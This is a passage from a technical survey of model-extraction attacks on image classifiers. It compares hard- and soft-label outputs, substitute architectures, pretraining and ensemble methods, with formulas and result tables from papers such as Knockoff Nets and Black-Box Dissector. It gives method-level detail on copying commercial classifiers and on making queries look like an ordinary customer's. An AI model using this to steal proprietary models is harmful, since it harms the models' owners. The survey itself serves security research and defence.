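| Answer B | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hard label for A or B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitute | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The attacker learns from answer A that the target gives "dog" and "cat" nearly equal probability, and from answer B that it gives almost all the probability for a fox image to "dog". If the target returns only the label "dog", the attacker cannot tell these two cases apart.

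This affects training directly. With the cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes the substitute's logit for class $k$ in proportion to

$$p_k - q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the target's probability for the class and $q_k$ the substitute's. For the fox, the pushes are:

| Trained on | Dog | Cat | Deer | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −0.14 | +0.32 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Answer B | +0.34 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.07 |
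| Hard label | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

If the target's real answer was B, training on the hard label does little harm, because it changes the copy's scores in almost the same way as B would. If the real answer was A, the hard label moves the copy's scores for both dog and cat in the wrong direction. Hard labels therefore do the most damage on images for which the target gives no class a clear lead, which is common with surrogate images.

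In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) sent an ImageNet photograph to a bird classifier. Its two highest probabilities were 0.1364 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.1165 for the common yellowthroat. A hard label would have given only "Anna's hummingbird", without showing how low its probability was.

### The truncation test in Knockoff Nets

Orekondy and colleagues measured how much accuracy a copy loses when it is trained on reduced outputs from their 256-class target, Caltech256. In one version they kept the highest few probabilities and set the rest to zero. In another they kept all 256 but rounded them. In the most severe version they kept only the name of the top class. The table compares each copy's accuracy with that of a copy trained on the full output.

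| What the target returns | Accuracy relative to full output |
|---|---|
| Top class only | 0.76× to 0.84× |
| Top two probabilities | 0.91× |
| Top five probabilities | 0.96× |
| All probabilities, to two decimals | 0.99× |

If a copy trained on the full output had 75% accuracy, one trained on hard labels would have between 57% and 63%, depending on the query budget. Sending more images did not remove the loss, but adding the second-highest probability recovered roughly half of it.

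Rounding to two decimals turns every probability below 0.005 into zero, which can erase most of the probabilities that a 256-class target returns. Accuracy still fell by only 1%, which suggests the attack depends on the few largest probabilities. Hinton and colleagues, by contrast, needed a raised temperature to bring out the small ones. The difference is probably due to the images. A teacher usually assigns nearly all its probability to one class when an image resembles its training data, while a target often spreads its probability over several classes when given an unfamiliar photograph.

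The top-two and top-five outputs have a further advantage over hard labels. Orekondy and colleagues did not rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the remaining probabilities $p'_k$ sum to $s$, the push on each logit becomes

$$p'_k - s\,q_k.$$

The top two probabilities for the hummingbird photograph sum to 0.25, so the photograph has about a quarter of the influence on training that it would have if they summed to 1. Low-confidence answers from the target therefore automatically count for less in the copier's training. With hard labels, every answer gets full weight, including the 14% guess.

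Orekondy and colleagues conclude that less informative outputs have minimal effect on the attack. This is fair when the classifier returns rounded probabilities or only the top five, but when it returns only hard labels, the copy loses between 16% and 24% of its accuracy.

### ActiveThief with and without probabilities

Pal and colleagues made the same comparison for three targets, using 10,000 ImageNet queries and the selection rule that had worked best for each. The table shows each copy's agreement with its target.

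| Target | Hard labels | Soft labels | Hard relative to soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.80% | 98.61% | 0.97× |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.20% | 77.29% | 0.83× |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 72.71% | 86.90% | 0.84× |

Pal and colleagues believe that soft labels work better because every image gives a signal to every output of the substitute. Hard labels also do this, as the fox example shows, but they always push every class except the chosen one towards zero, whether the target gave that class a probability close to the chosen one's or close to zero.

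Their other results show how many more queries hard labels require. On CIFAR-10, the same selection rule needed 30,000 hard-label queries to reach 78.26%, about what it achieved with 10,000 soft labels, so one soft label was about as useful as three hard ones. The ratio was slightly higher on traffic signs, where the best result with 30,000 hard labels, 86.71%, was still just below the result with 10,000 soft labels.

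### Why the loss varies

The 13-point loss on CIFAR-10 can't be compared directly with the 16% to 24% loss in the truncation test because the two are in different units. As a ratio, ActiveThief's CIFAR-10 result is 0.83×, which is within the range Orekondy and colleagues found. It is still lower than the 0.97× for MNIST, and the differences are larger when other studies are included.

How much accuracy a copy loses with hard labels depends partly on the number of classes. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used TinyImageNet as the pool, the CIFAR-10 copy trained on hard labels reached 0.90× its soft-label accuracy, while the CIFAR-100 copy reached only 0.54×. With 100 classes instead of 10, the copier has on average a tenth as many examples of each class, and the target can divide its probability among more classes. The pool also matters. With CIFAR-100 images as the pool, the ratio for the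 CIFAR-10 copy was 0.84×.

But the number of classes cannot by itself explain the size of the loss, because the 256-class Caltech256 target in the truncation test showed a much smaller loss than the CIFAR-100 target. The substitute in that test started with ImageNet weights, and ImageNet covers 42% of Caltech256's classes. A network that can already tell most kinds of object apart has less to learn from each prediction. The loss on MNIST may be small because ten digits are easy to tell apart, so even a rough copy agrees with the target on most images.

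### How Black-Box Dissector recovers the second class

If a service returns only hard labels, an attacker can still try to find the class the target ranked second. Wang and colleagues do this by covering part of the image and querying the target again. For example, if a photograph shows a dog beside a car and the target returns "dog", the attacker can hide the dog and resubmit the photograph. The target may then return "automobile", so the attacker learns two classes from one photograph but uses two queries.

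To hide the dog, the attacker has to know which pixels led to the answer. Wang and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a method for locating the regions of an image that raise a network's score for a class. A convolutional network's later layers produce feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where in the image the network has detected each learned feature. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $F^c$ is the network's score for class $c$, Grad-CAM first computes how much each feature contributes to the class:

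$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and discards negative values:

$$S^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The result is a heat map with high values in the image regions that support the class. The calculation requires the network's internal values, which the attacker does not have for the target. The attacker therefore runs it on the substitute and assumes that both networks rely on roughly the same regions.

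One round of the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker sends a batch of pool images to the target and trains the substitute on the hard labels.
2. For each image already sent, the attacker makes several copies and covers a rectangle in each with random pixel values. The size and shape of the rectangle are random, and its centre is more likely to fall where the heat map is high.
3. From these copies, the attacker keeps the one to which the substitute gives the lowest probability for the original label. This is the copy in which the erasure seems to have removed the most evidence.
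4. The attacker cannot afford to send an erased copy of every image, so the target receives only those that the substitute classifies most confidently. Wang and colleagues expect these to be the likeliest to get a new label.
5. The attacker trains the substitute again on the original images and the erased ones, each with the label that the target gave it.

### Why a wrongly placed erasure can still help

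Early in the attack, the substitute is a poor guide to which parts of an image affect the target's prediction. For example, the substitute may have learned to recognise dogs by the lawn they stand on. If the attacker then erases a patch of lawn, the target still labels the image "dog".

This query reveals no second class, but it is still useful because it gives the attacker two versions of the photograph with the same label, one with the lawn and one without it. A substitute that relied on the lawn will do badly on the second version, so training on both makes it rely more on the dog. Wang and colleagues show heat maps from successive stages of an attack, in which the substitute's areas of attention gradually come to match the target's.

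Photographs rarely contain rectangles of random pixels, so a target may change its answer because of the rectangle itself instead of what it hides. The attacker would then record a second class that was never in the picture. Even when the erasure works, it gives only the order of the top two classes. In the hummingbird example, the attacker might learn that the yellowthroat comes second, but not that it was nearly tied for first.

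### Training on the substitute's own averaged predictions

The second part of the attack deals with overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does poorly on new images. Hard labels on surrogate images make overfitting more likely, because the substitute learns many doubtful answers as if they were certain. Wang and colleagues found that their substitute's loss on test images was higher than its training loss suggested.

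Their remedy is self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own earlier predictions. The attacker takes images that have not gone to the target, makes $N$ copies of each, and erases a rectangle at a random place in every copy. The current substitute classifies the copies, and its average prediction becomes a soft label for the original image:

$$\tilde y(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q\big(\psi_i(x)\big),$$

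where $\psi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th erased copy and $q$ gives the substitute's probabilities. A new substitute then learns from these soft labels and from the target's hard labels together.

This step uses no queries, so it adds no information about the target, but it helps by making the substitute consistent. If hiding a corner of a picture changes the prediction from dog to cat, the averaged label is between the two, and training on it discourages such changes.

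### What the ablation implies

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The target had 91.56% accuracy, and the pool was the full 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each shrunk to the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Version of the attack | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 80.49% |
| Without guided erasing | 76.12% |
| Without self-distillation | 79.02% |
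| With weight decay doubled | 81.65% |

Guided erasing added 4.4 points and self-distillation 1.5. Karmakar and Basu found that the results of repeated attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier often differed by one or two points, so only the gain from guided erasing is clearly too large to be chance.

The last row shows the effect of doubling weight decay, which is a standard training setting and not part of the method. Weight decay reduces overfitting by keeping a network's weights small. Doubling it improved the copy by 1.2 points, almost as much as self-distillation, which is also meant to reduce overfitting. Wang and colleagues had previously used the same value as the earlier attacks, and they do not report results for those attacks with the value doubled. The original value was evidently not the best one for training on hard labels, and the earlier attacks might also have improved with the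 change, perhaps by more, since they have no self-distillation to limit overfitting.

Black-Box Dissector led the earlier attacks by several points at 30,000 queries, so better tuning probably would not close the whole gap. But comparing the attacks with the same weight decay is fair only if that value suits them all equally.

Wang and colleagues also copied a hosted waste-sorting classifier sold through Amazon's AWS Marketplace. They queried it with ImageNet photographs and tested the copies on 2,527 public images of waste. Their copy was 12.63 and 7.32 percentage points more accurate than copies made by two earlier attacks, so erasing also helps on targets that the researchers did not train.

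### InverseNet and reconstructed images

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *INVERSENET*, try to make each query more useful by sending images that resemble the target's training data. They borrow from model inversion, a family of attacks that reconstruct what a model's training images looked like from its predictions. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends 4,500 pool images, chosen with a k-center rule that compares the images themselves, and trains a first substitute.
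2. The attacker sends 4,500 more images, choosing those that the substitute classifies most securely. The measure is how far the pixels must change before the substitute switches class. ActiveThief's DFAL rule uses the same measure but picks the images that need the *least* change.
3. The attacker trains an inversion network, which works backwards. Its input is a prediction and its output is an image. Given a prediction of 1 for "frog" and 0 for everything else, it should produce a typical frog.
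4. The attacker makes many variants of these images by cropping, rotating, blurring and adding noise, sends 1,000 of them to the target, and retrains the substitute on the answers.

There is reason to doubt how much the third step can recover. When the target returns only hard labels, the inversion network sees just one input per class during training. If its loss is the squared difference between pixels, the best output it can give for class $k$ is

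$$G(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x \in S_k} x,$$

the plain average of all the pool images $S_k$ that the target put in that class. This is a blend of surrogate photographs. It may show what the target associates with frogs, but it is not a frog from the training set.

Most of the success of Gong and colleagues' attack came from ordinary photographs. In their ablation, removing all the reconstructed images lowered agreement by only about 2%. With 4,000 queries in each of the three stages, agreement on CIFAR-10 was 75.55%. Cutting the reconstructed images to 1,000 lowered it to 74.59%, while the same cut lowered it to 69.12% for the first batch of real photographs and 70.28% for the second.

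After 10,000 queries, InverseNet's CIFAR-10 copy agreed with its target on 75.4% of test images when the target returned only hard labels and 77.8% when it returned full probabilities. This 2.4-point gap is much smaller than ActiveThief's 13 points, but it does not show that InverseNet made up for the missing probabilities, because Gong and colleagues use them only in the first step. More than half of the queries therefore yield the same information in both versions.

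The 75.4% also cannot be compared with ActiveThief's 64.20% to judge the method, because the targets were different small convolutional networks, neither of them a ResNet, and the result depends heavily on the substitute. When Gong and colleagues replaced their small substitute with a ResNet-18, agreement at the same budget dropped to 64.3%.

They also attacked a commercial service, Alibaba Cloud's pornography detector, which returns one of three labels. The copy agreed with it on 76.87% of test images after 1,000 queries and 80.53% after 5,000. The pool was 135,325 images from the internet in five categories, three related to pornography, so much of it was problem-domain data. With only three classes, a hard label also omits little information.

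### Superpixel gradients

A few attacks assume that the target returns an explanation or a gradient with each prediction. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates gradients from ordinary predictions. A gradient shows how the prediction would change if each part of the image changed slightly, so the copier can match the target's sensitivity to the image as well as its predictions.

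The direct way to estimate a gradient is to alter one pixel value at a time and query the target after each change. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single image would take over 150,000 queries. Zhao and colleagues reduce the number by dividing the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture. They change one colour channel of a whole patch at once. If $E_j$ marks the values in patch $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change, the estimate for the patch is

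$$g_j = \frac{f(x + \varepsilon E_j) - f(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $f$ is a loss computed from the target's output.

The estimates are noisy, so the attacker discards the weak ones. By default, a positive gradient survives only if it is more than half as large as the largest positive one for that channel. If the positive gradients are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the last becomes zero. The attacker treats negative gradients separately in the same way. (The printed formula takes the maximum of the negative values, which is the weakest of them. The accompanying text makes clear that the strongest is intended.)

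The attacker can easily compute the substitute's gradients exactly, and averages them over each patch to give $Q'$, which can be compared with the target's filtered gradients $G$. Training then minimises the usual loss on predictions plus $1 - \cos(G, Q')$, which is zero when $G$ and $Q'$ point in the same direction. A further term trains the substitute on the target's predictions for the altered images.

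The shape of the patches strongly affects the copy's accuracy. On CUBS200 with 10,000 photographs, patches that followed colour and texture gave copies with 55.47% to 59.33% accuracy, depending on the algorithm. A regular grid gave 19.09%, although it used more queries than any of those algorithms. A copy trained to match misleading gradients can evidently be far less accurate than one trained on predictions alone.

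### Whether the extra queries are worth it

Zhao and colleagues compare attacks by how many real photographs they use. They argue that good photographs are scarce and that attackers should get as much as possible from each. Their attack does well by this measure. The table shows the accuracy of copies of the CUBS200 bird classifier when it returned full probabilities and both attacks chose ImageNet photographs with the k-center rule.

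| Photographs | Knockoff Nets | With superpixel gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 52.71% | 56.81% |
| 15,000 | 55.71% | 60.56% |
| 20,000 | 57.61% | 62.16% |
| 25,000 | 61.93% | 63.93% |

The gradient attack needs far more queries than Knockoff Nets, which sends each photograph once. Zhao and colleagues report 132,000 queries for 10,000 photographs and 271,000 for 20,000, or about 13 versions of each photograph. Knockoff Nets reached 61.93% with 25,000 queries, almost as much as the gradient attack reached with more than ten times as many. An attacker who has all of ImageNet would do better to send new photographs. The gradient attack makes sense only for an attacker who has few images but can make many queries.

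Even the figure of 13 may be too low. A table in the supplement gives an average of 137 queries per image for the same way of dividing images, or 1.37 million queries for 10,000 photographs. Other results in the paper are also unreliable. The Caltech256 results repeat most of the CUBS200 figures exactly, often under a different attack's name.

The method also needs very precise inputs and outputs. The change $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, but an ordinary image file stores each colour in 256 steps, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so saving the altered image in such a file would remove the change. Rounding the output to two decimals, which lowered the accuracy of Knockoff Nets by only 1%, would almost always hide the effect of such a small change.

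The attack cannot work with hard labels in the usual sense, where the target returns only the top class, because such a small change would almost never alter that class. Zhao and colleagues use "hard-label" for a setting in which the target also returns the top class's probability. In that setting, the copy of the bird classifier reached 34.12% with 20,000 photographs, compared with 61.21% when the target returned every probability.

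Zhao and colleagues also tested a flower classifier they had trained on Microsoft's Custom Vision service, which had 86.34% accuracy. With 30,000 ImageNet photographs, their copy reached 79.41%, compared with 75.24% for ActiveThief's and 74.50% for Knockoff Nets'. They report using the same settings as in the other experiments and do not explain how such small changes were preserved when the images were uploaded.

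The paper reports no results for attacks on CIFAR-10. Its method is not well suited to that dataset because the patches it uses typically contain 900 pixels or more, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024.

### Hard labels with relevant images

Later work still assumes hard labels, including data-free attacks such as the one in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024). For attacks with real images, experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues show that receiving only hard labels may make little difference when the pool suits the task. The table gives the accuracy of their pretrained ResNet-18 substitute against the two ResNet-34 targets, with random queries from CINIC-10, which shares CIFAR-10's classes and takes most of its pictures from ImageNet.

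| Queries | Target trained from random weights (93.61%) | Pretrained target (97.14%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.32% | 73.20% |
| 5,000 | 82.19% | 83.81% |
| 10,000 | 84.83% | 86.13% |
| 20,000 | 87.32% | 89.01% |
| 45,000 | 89.43% | 91.44% |

With 5,000 hard labels, both copies were already more accurate than the one Black-Box Dissector produced from general ImageNet photographs. The comparison is loose, because the substitute models differed and only one of them was pretrained. CINIC-10 as published also includes CIFAR-10's own images, which would help an attacker who drew any of them. But the result is what we would expect from the fox example. When a picture plainly shows a frog, the target gives frog nearly all the probability, so the hard label leaves out very little.

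On such images, however, the attacker learns little that is particular to the target. A hard label from an accurate classifier is nearly always the true class, which a person could have supplied. The target differs from other accurate classifiers in its mistakes, and copies reproduce these much less often than its correct answers. Oliynyk and colleagues trained substitutes on hard labels for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the same architecture as the target. When the target was a ResNet-34 trained from random weights, the copy gave the same answer on 98.44% of the test images that the target classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those it got wrong. For the pretrained target, the figures were 98.18% and 51.40%.

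## The substitute model: architecture, pretraining and ensembles

After collecting the target's outputs, the attacker must choose a network to train on them. The target's architecture is secret, so the attacker cannot just reuse it. Orekondy and colleagues argued that this hardly matters, because the aim is to reproduce the classifier's behavior, not its design. Earlier work on distillation had suggested that any reasonably complex student network would work.

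### Seven substitutes for two targets

Orekondy and colleagues tested this on Caltech256, their 256-class task of everyday objects. The targets were a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, an older 16-layer design without shortcut connections. They copied each target with seven networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and DenseNet-161, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The attacks used up to 40,000 queries.

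AlexNet was the worst substitute, and ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 were the best. A ResNet-34 copied the VGG-16 target about as well as a VGG-16 copied the ResNet-34 target. Orekondy and colleagues concluded that the attack works across architectures and that a more complex substitute helps, although it had not helped in their test on the face-analysis service.

"Complex" is a loose term here, because AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, nearly three times as many as ResNet-34, but is much less accurate on ImageNet. In ordinary fine-tuning, networks that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on new tasks. The ranking may therefore mean that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy make better copies, rather than that larger networks do.

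### Why larger substitutes did worse in SecurityNet

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked the published classifiers in their SecurityNet collection. When they replaced their usual ResNet-18 substitute with WRN-50, a wider residual network with 50 layers, the copies' accuracy fell by an average of 5.8% for house-number targets, 29.0% for CIFAR-10 targets and 47.3% for CIFAR-100 targets.

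The most likely reason is that the substitutes started from random weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute Orekondy and colleagues' better results on birds to starting from ImageNet weights, which implies that Zhang and colleagues' own substitutes did not. They also trained their ResNet-18 briefly, for 30 epochs on half of the target's own training images. For CIFAR-10 that is 25,000 images, or 750,000 counting repeats. A Knockoff Nets substitute trained for 100 epochs on 40,000 images processes 4 million. A large network that starts from random weights usually needs more training than a small one, and WRN-50 may not have had enough.

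The ResNet-18 results also suggest that network size did not limit the copies' accuracy. Copies of ImageNet classifiers averaged 36.3% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way reaches about 70%.

The two findings are therefore compatible, since larger substitutes helped when they started with useful features but hurt when they apparently had to learn everything from the transfer set. A proper test would train small and large substitutes from both starting points until they stopped improving, which neither study did. The starting point alone can matter a great deal, since pretraining produced a 32-point gain in the small CIFAR-10 experiment by Orekondy and colleagues.

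### The argument that copying is cheap

Knockoff Nets supports a broad claim: someone who knows nothing about a classifier can copy it for little more than the price of the queries. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The attacker can download a pretrained network to use as the substitute.
2. The pool is varied enough for the target's answers to cover all its classes.
3. The service returns the probability of every class.
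4. Nobody screens the queries and rejects images that don't belong to the task.

The first premise is true, since anyone can download a ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights. But in the main Knockoff Nets experiments, the target had also started from ImageNet weights, which may have made it much easier to copy.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose the owner takes a pretrained ResNet-34, leaves all its layers unchanged except the last, and trains only that one. The attacker downloads the same network, so both have the same features $\phi(x)$ for any image $x$. There are 512 of these features. If $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the last layer's weights and constant for class $k$, the target's answers satisfy

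$$\ln \frac{p_k(x)}{p_1(x)} = (w_k - w_1)\cdot \phi(x) + (b_k - b_1).$$

The attacker knows everything in this equation except the 512 differences in weights and the one difference in constants. Each query gives one equation for every class, so 513 queries with independent features are enough to reproduce the target's predictions exactly, whatever the images show. This is the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues, applied to the last layer of a deep network.

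Owners usually adjust the earlier layers too, so the equations no longer hold exactly. But two networks that started from the same weights probably still have much in common, including how they respond to photographs outside the target's classes. An attacker loses this advantage if the owner trained the target from random weights.

### Atli and colleagues' seven targets

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested the four premises most directly in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They first repeated Knockoff Nets under favourable conditions. They trained five ResNet-34 targets from ImageNet weights, three on datasets that Orekondy and colleagues had used and the other two on traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. The substitute, also a pretrained ResNet-34, learned from the target's full probabilities on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class.

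| Target | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Relative accuracy | In Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97× | 0.96× |
| CUBS200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.92× | 0.89× |
| Diabetic5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75× | 0.82× |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97× | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93× | not tested |

The results for everyday objects and birds confirm the original ones, although Atli and colleagues used 100,000 queries instead of 60,000. For eye disease, their copy was more accurate than the one in Knockoff Nets (53.5% against 47.7%), but its accuracy relative to its target was lower. The two relative accuracies are hard to compare because Atli and colleagues' target was much more accurate and their test set had 21,278 images instead of 1,000.

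Atli and colleagues then added two small targets from earlier work on extraction, a five-layer network for traffic signs and a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10, both trained from random weights. The study thus has seven targets, five of them ResNet-34s, and two of the seven classify CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result of 88.2% is for the ResNet-34, but a reader of the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) could easily attribute it to the nine-layer network, because the survey mentions "five complicated victim DNN models" but describes the training of only the two small networks.

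### Targets trained from scratch

Atli and colleagues attacked the small targets and the two matching ResNet-34 targets with two pretrained substitutes, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16. The small targets were much harder to copy.

| Target | Target accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97×) | 90.1% (0.92×) |
| GTSRB, five layers | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.60×) | 56.2% (0.61×) |
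| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93×) | 82.9% (0.88×) |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73×) | 64.7% (0.77×) |

Atli and colleagues list a mismatch in architecture among the things that weaken the attack, but their results suggest that its effect is minor. Against the ResNet-34 targets, the VGG-16 substitute scored about five points lower than the ResNet-34 substitute. Against small targets, the ResNet-34 substitute scored 27 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 40 points lower on traffic signs than it did against the ResNet-34 targets. VGG-16 did slightly better than ResNet-34 against both small targets.

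They attribute the large drop to the small targets not building on a pretrained model. This fits the argument about shared features, but the small targets also had fewer layers, a different training algorithm and lower accuracy, any of which could have contributed. A ResNet-34 trained from random weights would have been a better comparison.

Oliynyk and colleagues included a target trained from scratch in their CINIC-10 experiments. After 45,000 queries, their copies reached 0.96× its accuracy, compared with 0.94× for a pretrained ResNet-34 target. Training from scratch evidently does not protect a target by itself. But CINIC-10 images show the target's own classes, on which any two good classifiers will mostly agree. Most of the photographs that Atli and colleagues sent showed none of the target's classes. On such images, two networks may agree only if they have similar features. If this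 explanation is right, pretraining the target matters most when the attacker's images fall outside its classes, which is the setting Knockoff Nets is known for.

Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 18 disclosed whether the substitute was pretrained and only seven did so for the target. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether one attack beat another because of its method or because of its starting weights.

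### Classes that the pool barely covers

For the second premise, Atli and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 copy class by class. The table lists their figures next to the number of matching ImageNet classes counted earlier for each CIFAR-10 class.

| Class | Matching ImageNet classes | Target | Copy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deer | 0 | 95% | 84% | 11 |
| horse | 1 | 96% | 79% | 17 |
| airplane | 2 | 95% | 88% | 7 |
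| frog | 3 | 97% | 90% | 7 |
| cat | 5 | 89% | 86% | 3 |
| ship | 5 | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| truck | 5 | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| automobile | 9 | 97% | 95% | 2 |
| bird | 59 | 92% | 87% | 5 |
| dog | 118 | 88% | 84% | 4 |

The four classes with the fewest matches lost the most accuracy. Atli and colleagues noticed the low accuracy on deer and horses and traced it to the transfer set, in which the target had labelled few images as either. The attacker sent 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, which included about 100 pictures of horses and nearly 12,000 of dogs. The extra dog pictures helped little, since the copy lost as many points on dogs as on ships and trucks, which had about 500 pictures each. This pattern comes from ten classes in a single attack, so it is suggestive at most. The attack does show that a pool of 1,000 classes can still contain few images of a class the attacker needs.

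The copy nevertheless recognised 84% of the deer, probably because the target had labelled similar animals as deer. Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker could balance the transfer set by adding images for rare classes, as SwiftThief's selection rule later did.

They also used retinal scans, a pool with almost no variety, to attack the targets for other tasks. The copies' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%, so pretraining the substitute did not make up for such a narrow pool.

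A broad pool of images may not be enough without good starting weights. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the target's own training images with a subset of ImageNet, their copies' accuracy fell by an average of 19.0% for CIFAR-10 targets and 41.7% for CIFAR-100 targets. Even with the target's own images, their CIFAR-10 copies averaged 0.80× the target's accuracy. Atli and colleagues reached 0.93× with ImageNet photographs, but they used a pretrained substitute and four times as many images.

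### When the service returns only the top class

Atli and colleagues tested the third premise by repeating the attack with hard labels. The table also gives the accuracy from their main experiment, which used full probabilities too.

| Target | Main experiment | Full probabilities, repeated | Hard labels | Hard relative to repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% | 0.61× |
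| CUBS200 | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% | 0.33× |
| Diabetic5 | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 0.92× |
| GTSRB | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.99× |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 0.75× |

The first two columns describe the same attack on the same targets, but their results differ. In the second column, the CIFAR-10 copy is 17 points worse and the bird copy 16 points worse, while the eye-disease copy is six points better. Atli and colleagues do not explain the differences. They may have used fewer queries or other settings. For CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 and full probabilities, they report both 88.2% and 71.1%, without showing which is more typical.

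In the repeated experiment, hard labels severely reduced accuracy on the two tasks with 200 or more classes. For Caltech256, the loss was larger than the 16% to 24% that Orekondy and colleagues had measured. Among the other three tasks, CIFAR-10 lost 17.5 points and traffic signs, with 43 classes, lost less than one point, although Atli and colleagues describe the loss on all three as "low or zero".

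They also expect the attack to do worse against commercial services, which return only the top few labels. Clarifai returned ten at the time, and Google Cloud Vision returned up to 20 out of more than 10,000. This inference is weaker than the hard-label result, because in Knockoff Nets' truncation test the top five of 256 probabilities preserved 96% of the copy's accuracy. Ten or 20 labels may therefore be almost as good as the full list.

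On the fourth premise, Atli and colleagues built a filter that detects most surrogate images, except when the target's task is as general as Caltech256. They concluded that Knockoff Nets in its original form has limits but that extraction remains a threat. They argue that a realistic attacker would know the target's task and could collect suitable images from search engines or data vendors, so the queries would look like an ordinary customer's. They did not run such an attack, though the later CINIC-10 results support the part of their argument about accuracy. An attack of this kind also lacks the distinctive feature of Knockoff Nets, which is that it can copy a classifier without knowing its task.

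### Five substitutes at once

An attacker who doesn't know which architecture will work best can train several. *Army of Thieves*, by Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, uses five pretrained networks: AlexNet, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B2. Their designs differ so that they will make different mistakes. The ensemble outputs the class that at least three of the five networks predict.

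The attack follows ActiveThief's active-learning loop, using ImageNet as the pool and getting hard labels from the target. Of the 30,000 queries, 3,000 go to validation images and the rest to ten batches of 2,700. The first batch is random, and the predictions of all five networks determine each later batch.

Jindal and colleagues tested two selection rules. *Consensus entropy* averages the five sets of probabilities and picks the images whose average has the highest entropy. *Label disagreement* counts only each network's top class and picks the images whose votes have the highest entropy.

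The rules can select different images. Suppose all five networks return 0.40 for ship, 0.35 for truck and 0.25 for airplane on image P. On image Q, three networks return 0.95 for ship and 0.05 for truck, and the other two return the reverse.

| | Average probabilities (ship, truck, airplane) | Consensus entropy | Votes | Label disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image P | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | **1.08** | 5 ship | 0 |
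| Image Q | 0.59, 0.41, 0 | 0.68 | 3 ship, 2 truck | **0.67** |

Consensus entropy picks P, for which every network's prediction is uncertain. Label disagreement picks Q, for which the networks make confident but conflicting predictions, so at least two of them must differ from the target's answer. P might be a picture of a toaster, for which any CIFAR-10 classifier's prediction would be uncertain, including the target's. Label disagreement therefore seems better suited to a pool full of irrelevant images. But it is a coarse measure, because five votes can split in only seven ways, from unanimity to five different answers, and a great many of the 1.2 million images will have the same score.

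### Labels from the ensemble itself

After the last query, more than a million images remain unsent. Jindal and colleagues use some of them for further training, with labels that come from the ensemble instead of the target:

1. Each network classifies every unsent image and a slightly altered version of it, such as its mirror image.
2. The attacker discards images for which this small change alters the networks' predictions. The text of the paper rules out any change, while its algorithm lets one network change its answer.
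3. Of the remaining images, the attacker keeps those for which all five networks choose the same class, each with a probability of at least 0.9. That class becomes the image's *pseudo-label*.
4. The networks train on strongly altered versions of these images together with the images that the target labelled.

Like self-distillation in Black-Box Dissector, this training can make the networks more consistent without further queries, but it also reinforces any mistake that all five share.

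### What each stage added

Jindal and colleagues attacked ResNet-34 targets on four tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the ensemble's majority vote. The random baseline appears to be a single ResNet-34 substitute.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUBS200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 92.18% | 61.38% | 78.43% | 77.11% |
| Random queries | 75.64% | 43.00% | 59.01% | 33.78% |
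| Ensemble, consensus entropy | 81.90% | 48.62% | 62.76% | 38.83% |
| The same, with pseudo-labels | 82.50% | 50.09% | 60.81% | 39.29% |
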